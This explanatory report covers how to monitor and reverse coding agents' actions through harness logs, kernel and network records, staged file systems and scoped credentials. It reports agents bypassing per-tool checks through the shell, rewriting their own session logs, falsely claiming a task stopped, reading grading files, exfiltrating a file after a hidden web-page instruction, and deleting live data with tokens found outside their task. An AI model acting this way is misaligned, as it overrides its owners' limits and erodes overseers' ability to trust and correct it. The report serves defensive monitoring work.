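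The log does not show what happens inside a tool call. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a script which reads private keys and uploads them. The log contains only the command, not the files the script read or the address it contacted. Some model providers also encrypt the model's reasoning, so the log shows what the agent did but not why.

Wong and Chen (2026) note in *ExecWeave* that a logged command does not prove that the program ran. The log is evidence of what the agent requested, and another record has to confirm the effect. The log may be unreliable even as a record of requests, because many harnesses keep it in a file that the agent can edit.

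### Which protections agents lack

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines this weakness in a wider comparison of agents with operating systems. It argues that a coding agent now does much of an operating system's work, managing files, processes and network connections, loading extensions and saving its state between sessions. An operating system reserves ring 0, the processor's most privileged mode, for its kernel, but everything the agent's model outputs runs by default with the user's full authority, whether it came from the user's request or from a web page.

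They took 116 mechanisms from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents' documentation and source code and in the research literature. Starting from textbooks let them find protections that agents lack altogether, which a list of known attacks might not reveal. They gave each mechanism one of four main verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example | Mechanisms |
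|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Works essentially as in an operating system | Reading files | 11 |
| Degraded | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids | A check on file locations that covers only one tool | 26 |
| Missing | They found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task | 65 |
| Changed | The function exists but behaves differently | An activity log that the agent can rewrite | 14 |

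Nine mechanisms are also labeled "novel" because each involves a problem that arises with agents but not with operating systems. For example, the text a model processes is a computing resource that also costs money.

Li and colleagues separated equivalent mechanisms from degraded ones using Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions fails all three because the model may not follow it, other text in the prompt can override it, and nobody can verify its effect in advance.

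Agents turned out to have most of an operating system's functions but few of its protections. Only four of the 11 equivalent mechanisms are protections, and all four act at the border between the agent and the computer. Inside the agent, all six mechanisms for limiting resources were missing, along with nine of the 12 for files and five of the six for networking.

Documentation often does not show whether code enforces a limit or the model is merely told to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 of the mechanisms. Each run used a fresh, isolated container with no internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued fixed tool calls to show what the harness would block regardless of the model's behavior. In others, a real model chose the actions, usually with five repetitions.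 They judged the outcome by inspecting the container rather than reading the agent's messages.

The main finding was that access checks often apply to individual tools, not to the whole process. One agent's file tool refused to write outside the project folder, but the agent could still write there through its shell. In all five runs with a real model, the model ended up using the shell, and in four of those runs it did so after the file tool had refused. Similarly, two agents checked network addresses in their web-fetching tool but not in shell commands. These gaps appeared with approval prompts switched off. In their more cautious modes, two of the agents relied on a kernel-enforced sandbox or asked the user for approval.

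Several other results affect how far a monitor can trust an agent's records and controls:

- With approvals off, two of the three agents could rewrite the log of their own session. All three accepted a false entry in a saved session and passed it to the model as a message from the user.
- One agent reported that it had stopped a background task while the process kept running.
- Agents that the main agent started had the same power to write outside the project as the main agent, in all 45 runs.
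- All three agents accepted a false time from a tool, although a false date in a note changed no decision.
- Two agents use a second model to approve actions. When that model failed to give a usable answer, the harness blocked the action in all ten tests. But the second model bases its decision partly on text that the agent controls.

The model's behavior sometimes made up for a missing check. Most of the tools would overwrite a change that someone else had just made to a file, but the change survived in all 99 valid runs with a real model, usually because the model reread the file first. Clean runs like these are weak evidence of what would happen with a different model or a manipulated one.

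Of the 25 mechanisms tested, 16 behaved as the analysis had predicted, seven needed a more precise description, and two changed from missing to degraded. The final count of 65 missing mechanisms reflects those two changes. The experiments used one model, particular product versions and runs without a person present. When all five of five runs gave the same result, the true rate could still be as low as 57%. Of the 116 verdicts, 84 rest on the researchers' own analysis, without a test or a published measurement. Li and colleagues calculate that if those verdicts changed as often as the tested ones did, at least half of the mechanisms would still be missing.

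A log attached to one tool, like a check attached to one tool, misses what the agent does through other tools. A monitor therefore needs to be placed at a layer that the editor, the shell and every script all use.

### The operating system's record

On an ordinary computer, a program must make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. A monitor that records system calls therefore covers scripts and installed packages as well as the agent.

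Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy, a monitor that runs an agent in an isolated environment and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and any programs it starts. They gave 77 tasks to Codex with three models and ran each task three times. Among the tasks where all three runs passed the tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases. In 7%, the agent read the files used to grade it. The tests had not detected either behavior. In a separate security evaluation, AgentSpy's fixed rules detected four of five categories of attack and raised no false alarms in 50 runs. The monitoring caused no statistically significant slowdown.

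A record of system calls shows what an agent did but rarely why. It can show that the invoice agent opened a settings file, but not that the agent was looking for a token. It also covers only the local machine. Wong and Chen point out that local monitoring can show a request to a remote tool server but not what the server then does.

Some monitors check the list of running processes at intervals instead of recording every event. This works on more types of computer, but it can miss processes that start and finish between two checks. Wong and Chen's tool detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and in none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. The tool also increased running time by 62% on the longest workload and 409% on the shortest. These workloads consisted almost entirely of file operations and new processes, so the slowdown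 would probably be smaller for an agent that spends much of its time waiting for a model.

The agent cannot normally change what the kernel records, but with administrator rights it could switch off the recorder. Sending the record to another machine keeps the agent from editing it afterwards.

### How AgentSight links intentions to effects

A harness log contains an agent's intentions but misses some of their effects, and a system-call record contains only effects. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that combines the two without changing the agent's code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel.

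1. **Read the model traffic.** An agent encrypts its messages to the model, usually with a standard software library. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's functions for sending and receiving, so it copies each prompt before encryption and each response after decryption.
2. **Record the effects.** Other probes report when a program starts, opens a file or makes a connection. AgentSight builds a family tree of processes, starting with the agent, and discards events from the rest of the machine.
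3. **Match intentions to effects.** AgentSight links a model response to later events using three signals: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.
4. **Review the result.** AgentSight sends the linked events to a second language model, which assesses them as a security analyst would and returns an explanation with a confidence score.

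Suppose the invoice agent's model responds with a command to start the test database. A fifth of a second later, a process descended from the agent starts a database program with the same arguments. The process's ancestry, timing and arguments all match, so AgentSight links the database to that response.

In one test, a web page contained a hidden instruction that led an agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 recorded events to 37, and the second model flagged the upload as inconsistent with the agent's task of building a program. Other tests revealed an agent repeating the same failed search and a team of six agents delaying one another by locking shared files. These demonstrations do not show how often AgentSight misses a problem or raises a false alarm.

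Zheng and colleagues found that AgentSight slowed an agent by an average of 2.9%: 3.4% when it studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a program. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, ran similar tasks on a different machine and measured a slowdown of between 1.7% and 4.5%. With so few repetitions, differences of a percentage point or two may be noise. The second model also has to process each trace, which adds overhead that the running times do not include.

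The matching fails when an effect is delayed or comes from a process that neither the agent nor its descendants started. For example, the computer's scheduler starts the invoice agent's nightly test hours later. AgentSight discards the event because the scheduler is not one of the agent's descendants, and the time window for matching would have closed anyway. Bao and colleagues address this with labels that stay attached to files and processes.

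Matching can also link the wrong events. Wong and Chen designed their tool to link a command to a process only when exactly one recorded process fits. But if the right process is missing from the record and a similar one is present, the tool links the command to that one instead. On a machine with several agents, the tool could therefore attribute one agent's actions to another.

To capture the agent's conversation with the model, AgentSight's probes must also support the encryption library the agent uses. If they don't, AgentSight still records the agent's system calls. The second model reads text that may come from an attacker. Bühler and colleagues note that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a model acting as a judge, and they use fixed rules instead.

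### Network traffic

A firewall or other network monitor can record where a machine connects, when, and how much data it sends. If the monitor runs on separate equipment, the agent cannot edit its log. The monitor also covers every program on the machine, including ones the developer does not know about.

Most traffic is encrypted, but its size and timing can still give clues about the agent. *ANT* (2026), a dataset of agents' network traffic, describes bursts of traffic near the start of each new kind of behaviour. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a system that could identify which agent had produced a sample of encrypted traffic, with an F1 score of 0.866 (1 is perfect). But this kind of analysis requires a model trained for each agent and each provider, gives only probable answers, and cannot identify the process or user responsible.

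Knowing which service an agent connects to may not be enough to tell what it does there. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) gives the example of a network rule that lets an agent reach a payment service but does not control which payments it makes. Likewise, a firewall might allow the invoice agent to connect to the cloud service without showing that the agent was downloading customer records.

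Network monitoring works best when the connection itself is suspicious. *Let It Flow* reports that the developers of ROME, a language model trained for agent work, discovered tunnelling and cryptocurrency mining this way. The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which flagged a burst of policy violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled mining. The team's training metrics had not alerted them.

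The team initially suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals across several runs. They then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records. The unusual traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the tool calls that had led to it. The team needed the firewall alerts to notice the problem and the logs to find its cause.

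### The receiving service's log

When an agent uses an outside service, the service often has the only full record of the effect. A cloud database may log which customer records someone downloaded, and an email provider has a record of which messages it delivered. The agent usually cannot alter these logs unless its credential also lets it control the logging.

A service's log identifies the account that made a request, but it may not show that an agent was using the account. *Five Primitives* notes that if an agent uses a person's credential, every later log attributes its actions to that person. Even if the agent has its own identity, its reasons are recorded elsewhere. AWS's *Monitoring overview*, the documentation for one of Amazon's cloud agents, explains that the main activity log includes the agent's requests to other AWS services but not its reasoning, tool calls or conversations,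 which are in a separate journal.

An investigator therefore has to combine records that different organisations may hold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in all their environments.

A July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows how a victim's lack of access to the agent's records can delay an investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the main part of the attack began on July 8, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. An internal OpenAI monitor did not raise an alert about unusual identity-related requests until July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence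 that its own agents were responsible. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that Hugging Face could detect and contain the attack, but nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI as the source. OpenAI had the records that did, but an outside victim had no efficient way to find the right session among them.

### What each place shows in the invoice run

Suppose the invoice agent used the harness's own tools to edit the code, read the settings file and write the note. It did the rest with shell commands, including a script that downloaded and saved the customer records. The operating-system record covers the agent and every process descended from it.

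| Effect | Agent's report | Harness log | Operating-system record | Network traffic | Service's log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the invoice code | Yes | The exact edit | The file that changed | No | No |
| Installed a package for every project | Perhaps | The command | Every file and process involved | A download from the package registry | A download, in the registry's log |
| Left a test database running | Perhaps the start | The start command | The start, with no matching end | No | No |
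| Read the cloud token | Unlikely | Yes, including the token | The settings file being opened | No, because the token leaves in an encrypted prompt | No |
| Downloaded customer records | Perhaps | The command that ran the script | The connection and the amount of data | The connection and the amount of data | Which records, if the service logs reads |
| Left the records in a temporary folder | Unlikely | Only if the script's text is in the log | A new file, with no deletion | No | No |
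| Wrote a note for later sessions | Perhaps | The full text | The file that changed | No | No |
| Scheduled the test every night | Perhaps | The command | The changed schedule, but not the later runs | No, unless the test uses the network | No |

The harness log records most of the agent's changes here because the agent made them through explicit commands. If a script in the new package had downloaded the records, the log would contain only the installation command. The operating-system record would still include the connection and the new file.

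The operating-system record contains some trace of all eight effects. The developer would also need the cloud service's log to find out which customers were affected, and the harness log to learn why the agent downloaded their records. The network record adds little in this case, but it would matter if the agent disabled or avoided the recorder on the machine.

### Recording everything or only a sample

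Each extra record costs money to store and takes time to review. On their longest workload, Wong and Chen's tool produced 12.4 megabytes of data in 6.7 seconds. At that rate, it would produce about 6.7 gigabytes an hour on each machine, though their workloads were unusually busy.

In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) argue that recording every model call, reasoning step and tool call is impractical for a large organisation such as a bank. They recommend recording less detail and concentrating on high-risk uses, so that an agent checking loan applications gets more monitoring than one summarising meetings. They point to network security, where companies cut costs by logging, for example, one data packet in every thousand. Reviewers' time is also limited, and security staff already receive thousands of alerts a day.

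The reply is that a sample can miss a single irreversible act. If a monitor records each event with probability p, its chance of missing all of k similar events is

P(miss all) = (1 − p)ᵏ

If a monitor samples each event with probability p = 1/1,000, it has about a 95% chance of recording at least one packet from a 3,000-packet file transfer. A command that deletes a database is one event, so the monitor would miss it 99.9% of the time. Packet sampling suits network security because large transfers consist of many packets, but the harm an agent does may depend on one action.

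In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data, 1,148 of 355,942 tool calls (0.3%) matched patterns for commands that are hard to undo, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. A random sample of one call in a thousand would contain about one of them. A rule that kept every matching call would capture them all while storing only 0.3% of the log. It would still miss a deletion inside a script, so a similar rule should also run on the operating-system record.

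Srikumar and Nguyen give Anthropic as an example of this approach. It reduced the compute overhead of the classifiers that check its models' output from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the small share that the first check flagged. Unlike packet sampling, this examines everything at least once. It can still miss harm that the first check doesn't flag. Sampling is a poor way to catch a single act, but a developer can use it to estimate how often the first check misses harm, by running the second check on a random sample of unflagged events.

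Setting the level of monitoring by the agent's job alone is risky, because an agent that summarises meetings can delete files if it has a shell. The level should also depend on what the agent can reach. A developer who monitors only a sample of a channel's activity cannot count that channel as covered, because the monitor might miss a given effect there.

Privacy is a stronger reason to limit recording than storage costs. AgentSight copies prompts and responses in readable form, and Wong and Chen warn that detailed records can contain source code, secrets and file contents. In the invoice case, a full harness log would include the cloud token, so anyone who could read the log could also access the customer records.

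The developer can reduce this risk without dropping events. For each event, the monitor can record the time, the process, the type of effect and the file or address involved, but not the contents. If a rule flags an event, the monitor can also keep its contents briefly, with any credentials removed. File names and addresses can be sensitive too, so Srikumar and Nguyen recommend deciding in advance who may read the records and how long to keep them. A record that the agent downloaded the customer table is enough to start an investigation, so the monitor doesn't need its own copy of the table.

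## Tracking and reversing changes to files

A developer can usually undo a change to a file if an earlier version exists and the developer knows which file changed. The harness log does not reliably identify the changed file, because it records the file names the agent used, and the operating system may resolve those names to unexpected files.

### Why a path can lead somewhere else

A path is the address of a file or folder. The operating system resolves a path, or works out which stored file it refers to, only when a program uses it, and several things can change the result.

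A link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder elsewhere. Linux and macOS mostly use symbolic links, and Windows has a similar link for folders called a junction. A program that doesn't check for links will treat a linked folder as an ordinary subfolder, but anything it does inside that folder happens in the other location. A hard link is a second name for the same stored file, so an edit made under one name also appears under the other.

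A relative path, such as "build/output", starts from the folder the command runs in. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, Claude Code lost track of its current folder after the user interrupted it. A command meant to empty a build subfolder then ran in the project's main folder. The command used the wildcard "*", which the shell replaces with the names of the files in the current folder, so a log of the command contains the asterisk but not the file names. Similarly, the tilde ("~") stands for the user's home folder. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the home folder instead.

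A synchronised cloud folder may hold only empty placeholders for files whose contents are online. One agent copied such placeholders out of iCloud and then deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. When a user has redirected a folder to a second drive, a command that names the folder on the first drive changes files on the second. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user reports losing about 240 GB, much of it from a Downloads folder redirected this way. Changes to a shared folder also affect everyone else who uses it.

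### How a clean-up script deleted 48,000 live files

In September 2026, a developer reported in a since-deleted Reddit post that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. Nobody has independently confirmed how many files were lost.

The agent had been repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options, and it completed most of its tasks. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the job that went wrong was rebuilding a testing environment. The fullest account is a Russian news report, *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), which draws on the developer's analysis. The developer had asked the agent to refresh a mirror, a second copy of the project. An existing script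 could not refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new one that would delete the old copy.

The mirror contained 614 junctions. For example, a junction at C:\mirror\data might lead to C:\project\data in the live project. A script that deletes everything under C:\mirror would then reach C:\mirror\data\prices.csv, which Windows resolves to C:\project\data\prices.csv. The agent's script deleted the files that the junctions led to, but not the junctions themselves. Deleting a junction would have removed only the link.

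The script's own log showed a total of 55,550 deletions. The developer attributed 48,218 of them (87%) to the live project, and the other 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. A harness log would have contained the command that started the script and perhaps the script's text. Both probably named only the mirror, so someone who had approved deleting it would have seen nothing wrong with either. A record of the resolved path of each deletion would have shown that files in the live project were being deleted too.

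Little was recoverable. The script also deleted files in the project's .git folder, where the version-control program Git keeps earlier versions, and SC Media UK reports that the file history could not be recovered. The developer admitted having no up-to-date copy in a remote repository. Even if the mirror had survived, it would have been a poor backup, because much of it evidently consisted of links to the deleted files. The agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, but the script had already finished.

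Backups fail in other ways too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 case in which a Swedish television production had to recut a whole season from raw footage because its backup system had failed. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes a venture capitalist who could recover family files that Claude had deleted because iCloud keeps removed files for 30 days.

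### How agents damage files

To find out how typical such cases are, Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences in the 207 of their 290 reports that had confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label the full set, and reviewed its work. The percentages below leave out reports that lacked the relevant fact.

Agents overwrote files in 44% of the reports, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. Overwriting can be harder to notice than deletion, because the file is still there. Some agents replaced working code with unfinished stubs, and others replaced real data with made-up data. In 42% of the reports the harm reached beyond the project folder, so a monitor that watches only that folder would miss much of the harm.

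The agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Most users noticed the damage at once, but 10% noticed only later and 8% remained unaware. In 40% of cases at least some of the loss was permanent. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse.

Safeguards had often been in place. In 52 of the 290 reports, a filter that checked a command's text misclassified its effect. User approval also gave weak protection. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request for approval didn't show what the command would do.

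### What ordinary undo features leave out

Many coding agents can undo some of their changes to files, but often only those made in one way. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt and can restore files to that point. Anthropic's documentation says that checkpoints cover edits made with the agent's file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands. They also exclude most edits by subagents, which are agents that the main agent starts, and restoring skips any file that is a symbolic or hard link. Restoring a checkpoint would therefore not have reversed changes made by a shell script like the one in the September case.

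*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that can undo changes in two ways. A log stores the previous contents of every file the agent's own tools change, so the user can reverse the latest operation with one command. Because this log does not record changes made in other ways, OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project folder in a separate Git repository and compares the folder with them.

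Using Git directly is less reliable. Git tracks selected files in one project and skips files the developer has told it to ignore, which tend to be large or contain passwords. It stores its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete, as happened in September.

Snapshot systems also have gaps. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the files in an agent's workspace but not empty folders or most permission settings. If the workspace is a Git repository, *AgentRewind* restores the files but not the repository's history, so any history the agent had rewritten would stay rewritten alongside the old files.

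### How YoloFS holds changes for review

Zhong and colleagues move tracking and undo into the file system, the part of the operating system that every file operation passes through. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files. The agent's commands can reach no other file system, so YoloFS handles file operations from scripts and installed packages the same way as those from the agent's own tools.

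YoloFS uses staging: it keeps every change separate from the real files until the user accepts it. A table in memory maps each changed path to a new version in a separate store, an existing file at another location, or nothing. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to the store and directs later reads and writes to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS maps its path to nothing and leaves the real file alone. When the agent renames a folder, YoloFS points the new name at the old location without copying anything, which matters if the folder is large. To the agent, this looks like an ordinary disk containing all its changes.

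At the end of the session, YoloFS lists the files that the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed. The user, but not the agent, can then commit the changes, which applies them to the real files, or abort, which discards them. Because the operating system resolves links before YoloFS handles the operation, a deletion through a link should appear in the list under the file's real location.

YoloFS also lets the agent correct its own mistakes. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of what that command changed. The snapshot is just a marker in a running journal of changes, and YoloFS writes a new version of a staged file if the agent edits it after a marker. An agent that notices a mistake can return to an earlier marker. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if it needs them, and the user can still see what went wrong.

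Undoing file changes cannot reverse the reading of a secret, so YoloFS can ask the user before allowing access. Each path has one of five settings: allow everything, ask before anything, ask before writing, allow reading only, or deny everything. A folder's setting applies to its contents unless a more specific one overrides it. When an operation needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS refuses the operation. The user can turn an answer into a lasting rule, but the agent cannot change the rules or answer for the user.

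### How well YoloFS worked

The evaluation's first part used 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging script deleted the source code. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code was unavailable. The second part used 112 routine tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, some involving files outside the project or behind a link. Zhong and colleagues ran Claude Code with and without YoloFS, and compared it with three other coding agents.

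| | Claude Code with YoloFS | Claude Code | Codex | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-damage tasks that harmed real files, out of 11 | 0 before the user's review | 10 | Asked the user each time | 10 | 9 |
| Routine tasks completed | 99% | 98% | 100% | 96% | 75% |
| Questions to the user per routine task | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.2 |

With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks, although nobody had told it to look for any. After a code-checking command, for example, it found two files missing, judged this unusual for such a tool, and undid the change. In the other three tasks, it accepted the damage as normal. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them.

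The evaluation doesn't show whether a user would have rejected them, because a program stood in for the user and approved every request it could. It counts how often YoloFS interrupts people, not how well they decide. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out more than it would among thousands of files. All 11 commands were harmful, so those tests don't show how often an agent would undo a legitimate change. Claude Code ran on Sonnet 4.6, and newer models may notice more.

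YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing a large staged file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system. In a test that repeatedly built the Linux kernel, the only notable delay was 3.5 seconds at the end to commit more than 100,000 files. But YoloFS works only on Linux, so it could not have protected the Windows project in the September case.

### From snapshot to commit

A developer without YoloFS can follow much the same procedure with ordinary tools.

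1. **Resolve every path.** Before a command deletes or overwrites anything, turn each path into a full address, follow the links and expand the wildcards into a list. Stop if any result lies outside the permitted folders. A clean-up script should delete a link without entering it, and it should check each path at the moment of deletion, since another program can change a link after an earlier check.
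2. **Take a snapshot.** Include every folder the agent can change, even outside the project, along with the files Git ignores. Store it where the agent has no write access.
3. **Let the agent work on a copy.** Check that no link in the copy leads back to the original. Copying everything can be slow, so some systems store only the differences. BranchFS, a file system described in *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026), gives the agent a branch that looks like a full copy but contains only the files it has changed.
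4. **Compare before and after.** File sizes and dates are not enough, because a program can change a file without altering its size and then reset its date. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, will reveal the change. Permissions and links need a separate comparison.
5. **Commit the approved changes.** First check that nobody else has edited the original files since the snapshot. If a colleague has changed a file that the agent also changed, someone has to merge the two versions. Apply the approved changes together, so that a failure halfway does not leave a mixture of old and new files.

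For step 4, let B be the set of paths before the run, A the set afterwards, and h the hash of the file at a given path. Then

created = A − B

deleted = B − A

modified = {p in both A and B : h_after(p) ≠ h_before(p)}

Suppose the invoice agent works on a copy with 5,000 files, and there are 5,212 when it finishes. The comparison finds 225 changes, whereas counting files would show only 212.

| What the agent did | Created | Modified | Deleted | Decision |
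|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited the invoice code | 0 | 1 | 0 | Commit |
| Installed a package for every project | 210 | 7 | 2 | Discard, and install it inside the project |
| Started a test database | 2 | 0 | 0 | Stop the database, then discard |
| Left customer records in a temporary folder | 1 | 0 | 0 | Discard, and investigate |
| Wrote a note for later sessions | 1 | 0 | 0 | Ask the developer |
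| Scheduled the test every night | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ask the developer |
| Total | 214 | 9 | 2 | |

The totals match the count, since 5,000 + 214 − 2 = 5,212. The developer asked for only one of the 225 changes. The seven modified and two deleted package files deserve the most attention, because another project may depend on the old versions. If the developer commits only the invoice code, 4,999 of the original 5,000 files stay unchanged.

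In the September case, the same arithmetic could have served as a warning before anything was lost. The old mirror had 7,332 files of its own, but a list of what the script was about to delete would have had 55,550 entries.

### Changes that a comparison cannot show

The table has no row for the cloud token because reading a file doesn't change its contents. Even YoloFS records a read in its journal only if it prompted the user or blocked the read, not if a rule already allowed it. In the tests, agents could read files inside the project without YoloFS prompting the user. If the invoice project's settings file is in the project folder, the agent could read the token without leaving a journal entry, unless the developer had set a stricter rule for that file.

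A comparison also misses files that the agent creates and deletes between the two snapshots. If the agent had deleted the customer records after using them, the comparison would not have included the row that led the developer to investigate. Taking snapshots more often catches more of these files. A snapshot after every command would include the records if one command saved them and a later command deleted them, but not if a single script did both. Detecting the file in that case requires a record of each operation, such as the YoloFS journal or the operating system's record of system calls.

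Restoring files also does not bring back data that has already left the machine. *AgentRewind* does not undo network requests, calls to outside services or processes outside the workspace. *Planarian* (2026) saves local files and remote state, such as a database, as a single version and restores both together. This works only for systems the developer can snapshot, so it cannot remove a sent email from the recipient's inbox.

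## Limiting and tracing the use of credentials

The cloud token gave the invoice agent access to a system outside the machine, much as holding a carton lets a robot arm hit objects it could not otherwise reach. A comparison of files cannot reveal the token.

### Why an agent can use keys that nobody gave it

On most computers, a program inherits the access of the user who starts it, whether or not the task needs that access. This is one source of an agent's ambient authority. The operating system checks whose account a program runs under, but not which task it is working on, so the invoice agent can open any settings file that the developer can.

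The agent may get a key without even opening a file. Developers often store keys in environment variables, named values that a program passes to the programs it starts. If the harness starts with a cloud key in its environment, each shell command normally receives the key as well. Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1 in such a setting, and it accessed the secrets in all ten runs without protections.

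Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so an agent that can read a file containing a token gains whatever access the token grants. With such a token, an agent whose only tools read files and send web requests could delete a cloud database, even though none of its tools is designed for databases.

### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a related problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a folder called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the folder. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output.

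The folder also contained the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system let it overwrite the records.

Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the permission meant for statistics, and could not indicate which one it was using. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because SYSX held other sensitive files and some users had good reasons to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

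Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorise their holder to use it. Under this design, the user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file holds no capability for it, and so cannot pass one to the compiler.

An agent can be a confused deputy in this way. Goel describes a company agent with access to all the company's source code. An employee who cannot open a project can ask the agent to fetch it, and the agent does so with its own authority. An agent that finds a key by itself differs slightly because nobody has misled it, but it also combines authority from separate sources, and nothing ties the key to the task its owner created it for.

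### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gives the account of the hosting company, Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

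The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing, when a credential did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk in Railway's cloud. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single delete request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The API required no confirmation, and by Crane's account the deletion took nine seconds.

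When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The request contained a volume's identifier and a token that worked on every volume in the account. If the agent had held only a capability, in Hardy's sense, for the staging volume, its wrong guess could not have affected production.

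Accounts differ on which credential the agent used. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an Amazon cloud key and then searched for the backups. Crane and Railway both describe a Railway token and one deletion request. The token was Crane's own, which he had created to add and remove web domains. It had full permissions, but nobody had given it to the agent, although Railway's chief executive described the AI as "granted a fully permission API token" in a statement quoted by Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*.

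The accounts of the backups conflict partly because Crane wrote his during the outage. Railway stored a customer's backups on the same volume as the data, so Crane believed they were gone and restored a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the customer's dashboard. Leib reports that Railway restored the data on the Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, and that Crane confirmed this.

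Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every token had full access. Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to a workspace, a project or one environment within a project, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious. These limits control where a token works, but apart from a separate login system for outside apps, Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what a token can do there. If Crane needed to manage production domains, even the narrowest ordinary token might have been able to delete the production volume.

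### What would have changed the outcome

| Step | Token that can only change domains | Recent backup that Crane could restore | Log of file access and API requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets a credential mismatch | No change | No change | Records the failure |
| It finds a token in an unrelated file | No change | No change | Records that the agent opened the file |
| It asks Railway to delete the volume | Railway refuses | No change | Records the token and the request |
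| PocketOS loses its live data | Does not happen | Crane restores it the same day | Shows what the agent deleted and which token to cancel |

A log alone could not have saved the data, because nobody could have read it and reacted in nine seconds. A delay before the deletion took effect would have been more useful. Railway's dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API did not. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum about a loss on 13 April, an employee told another customer that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

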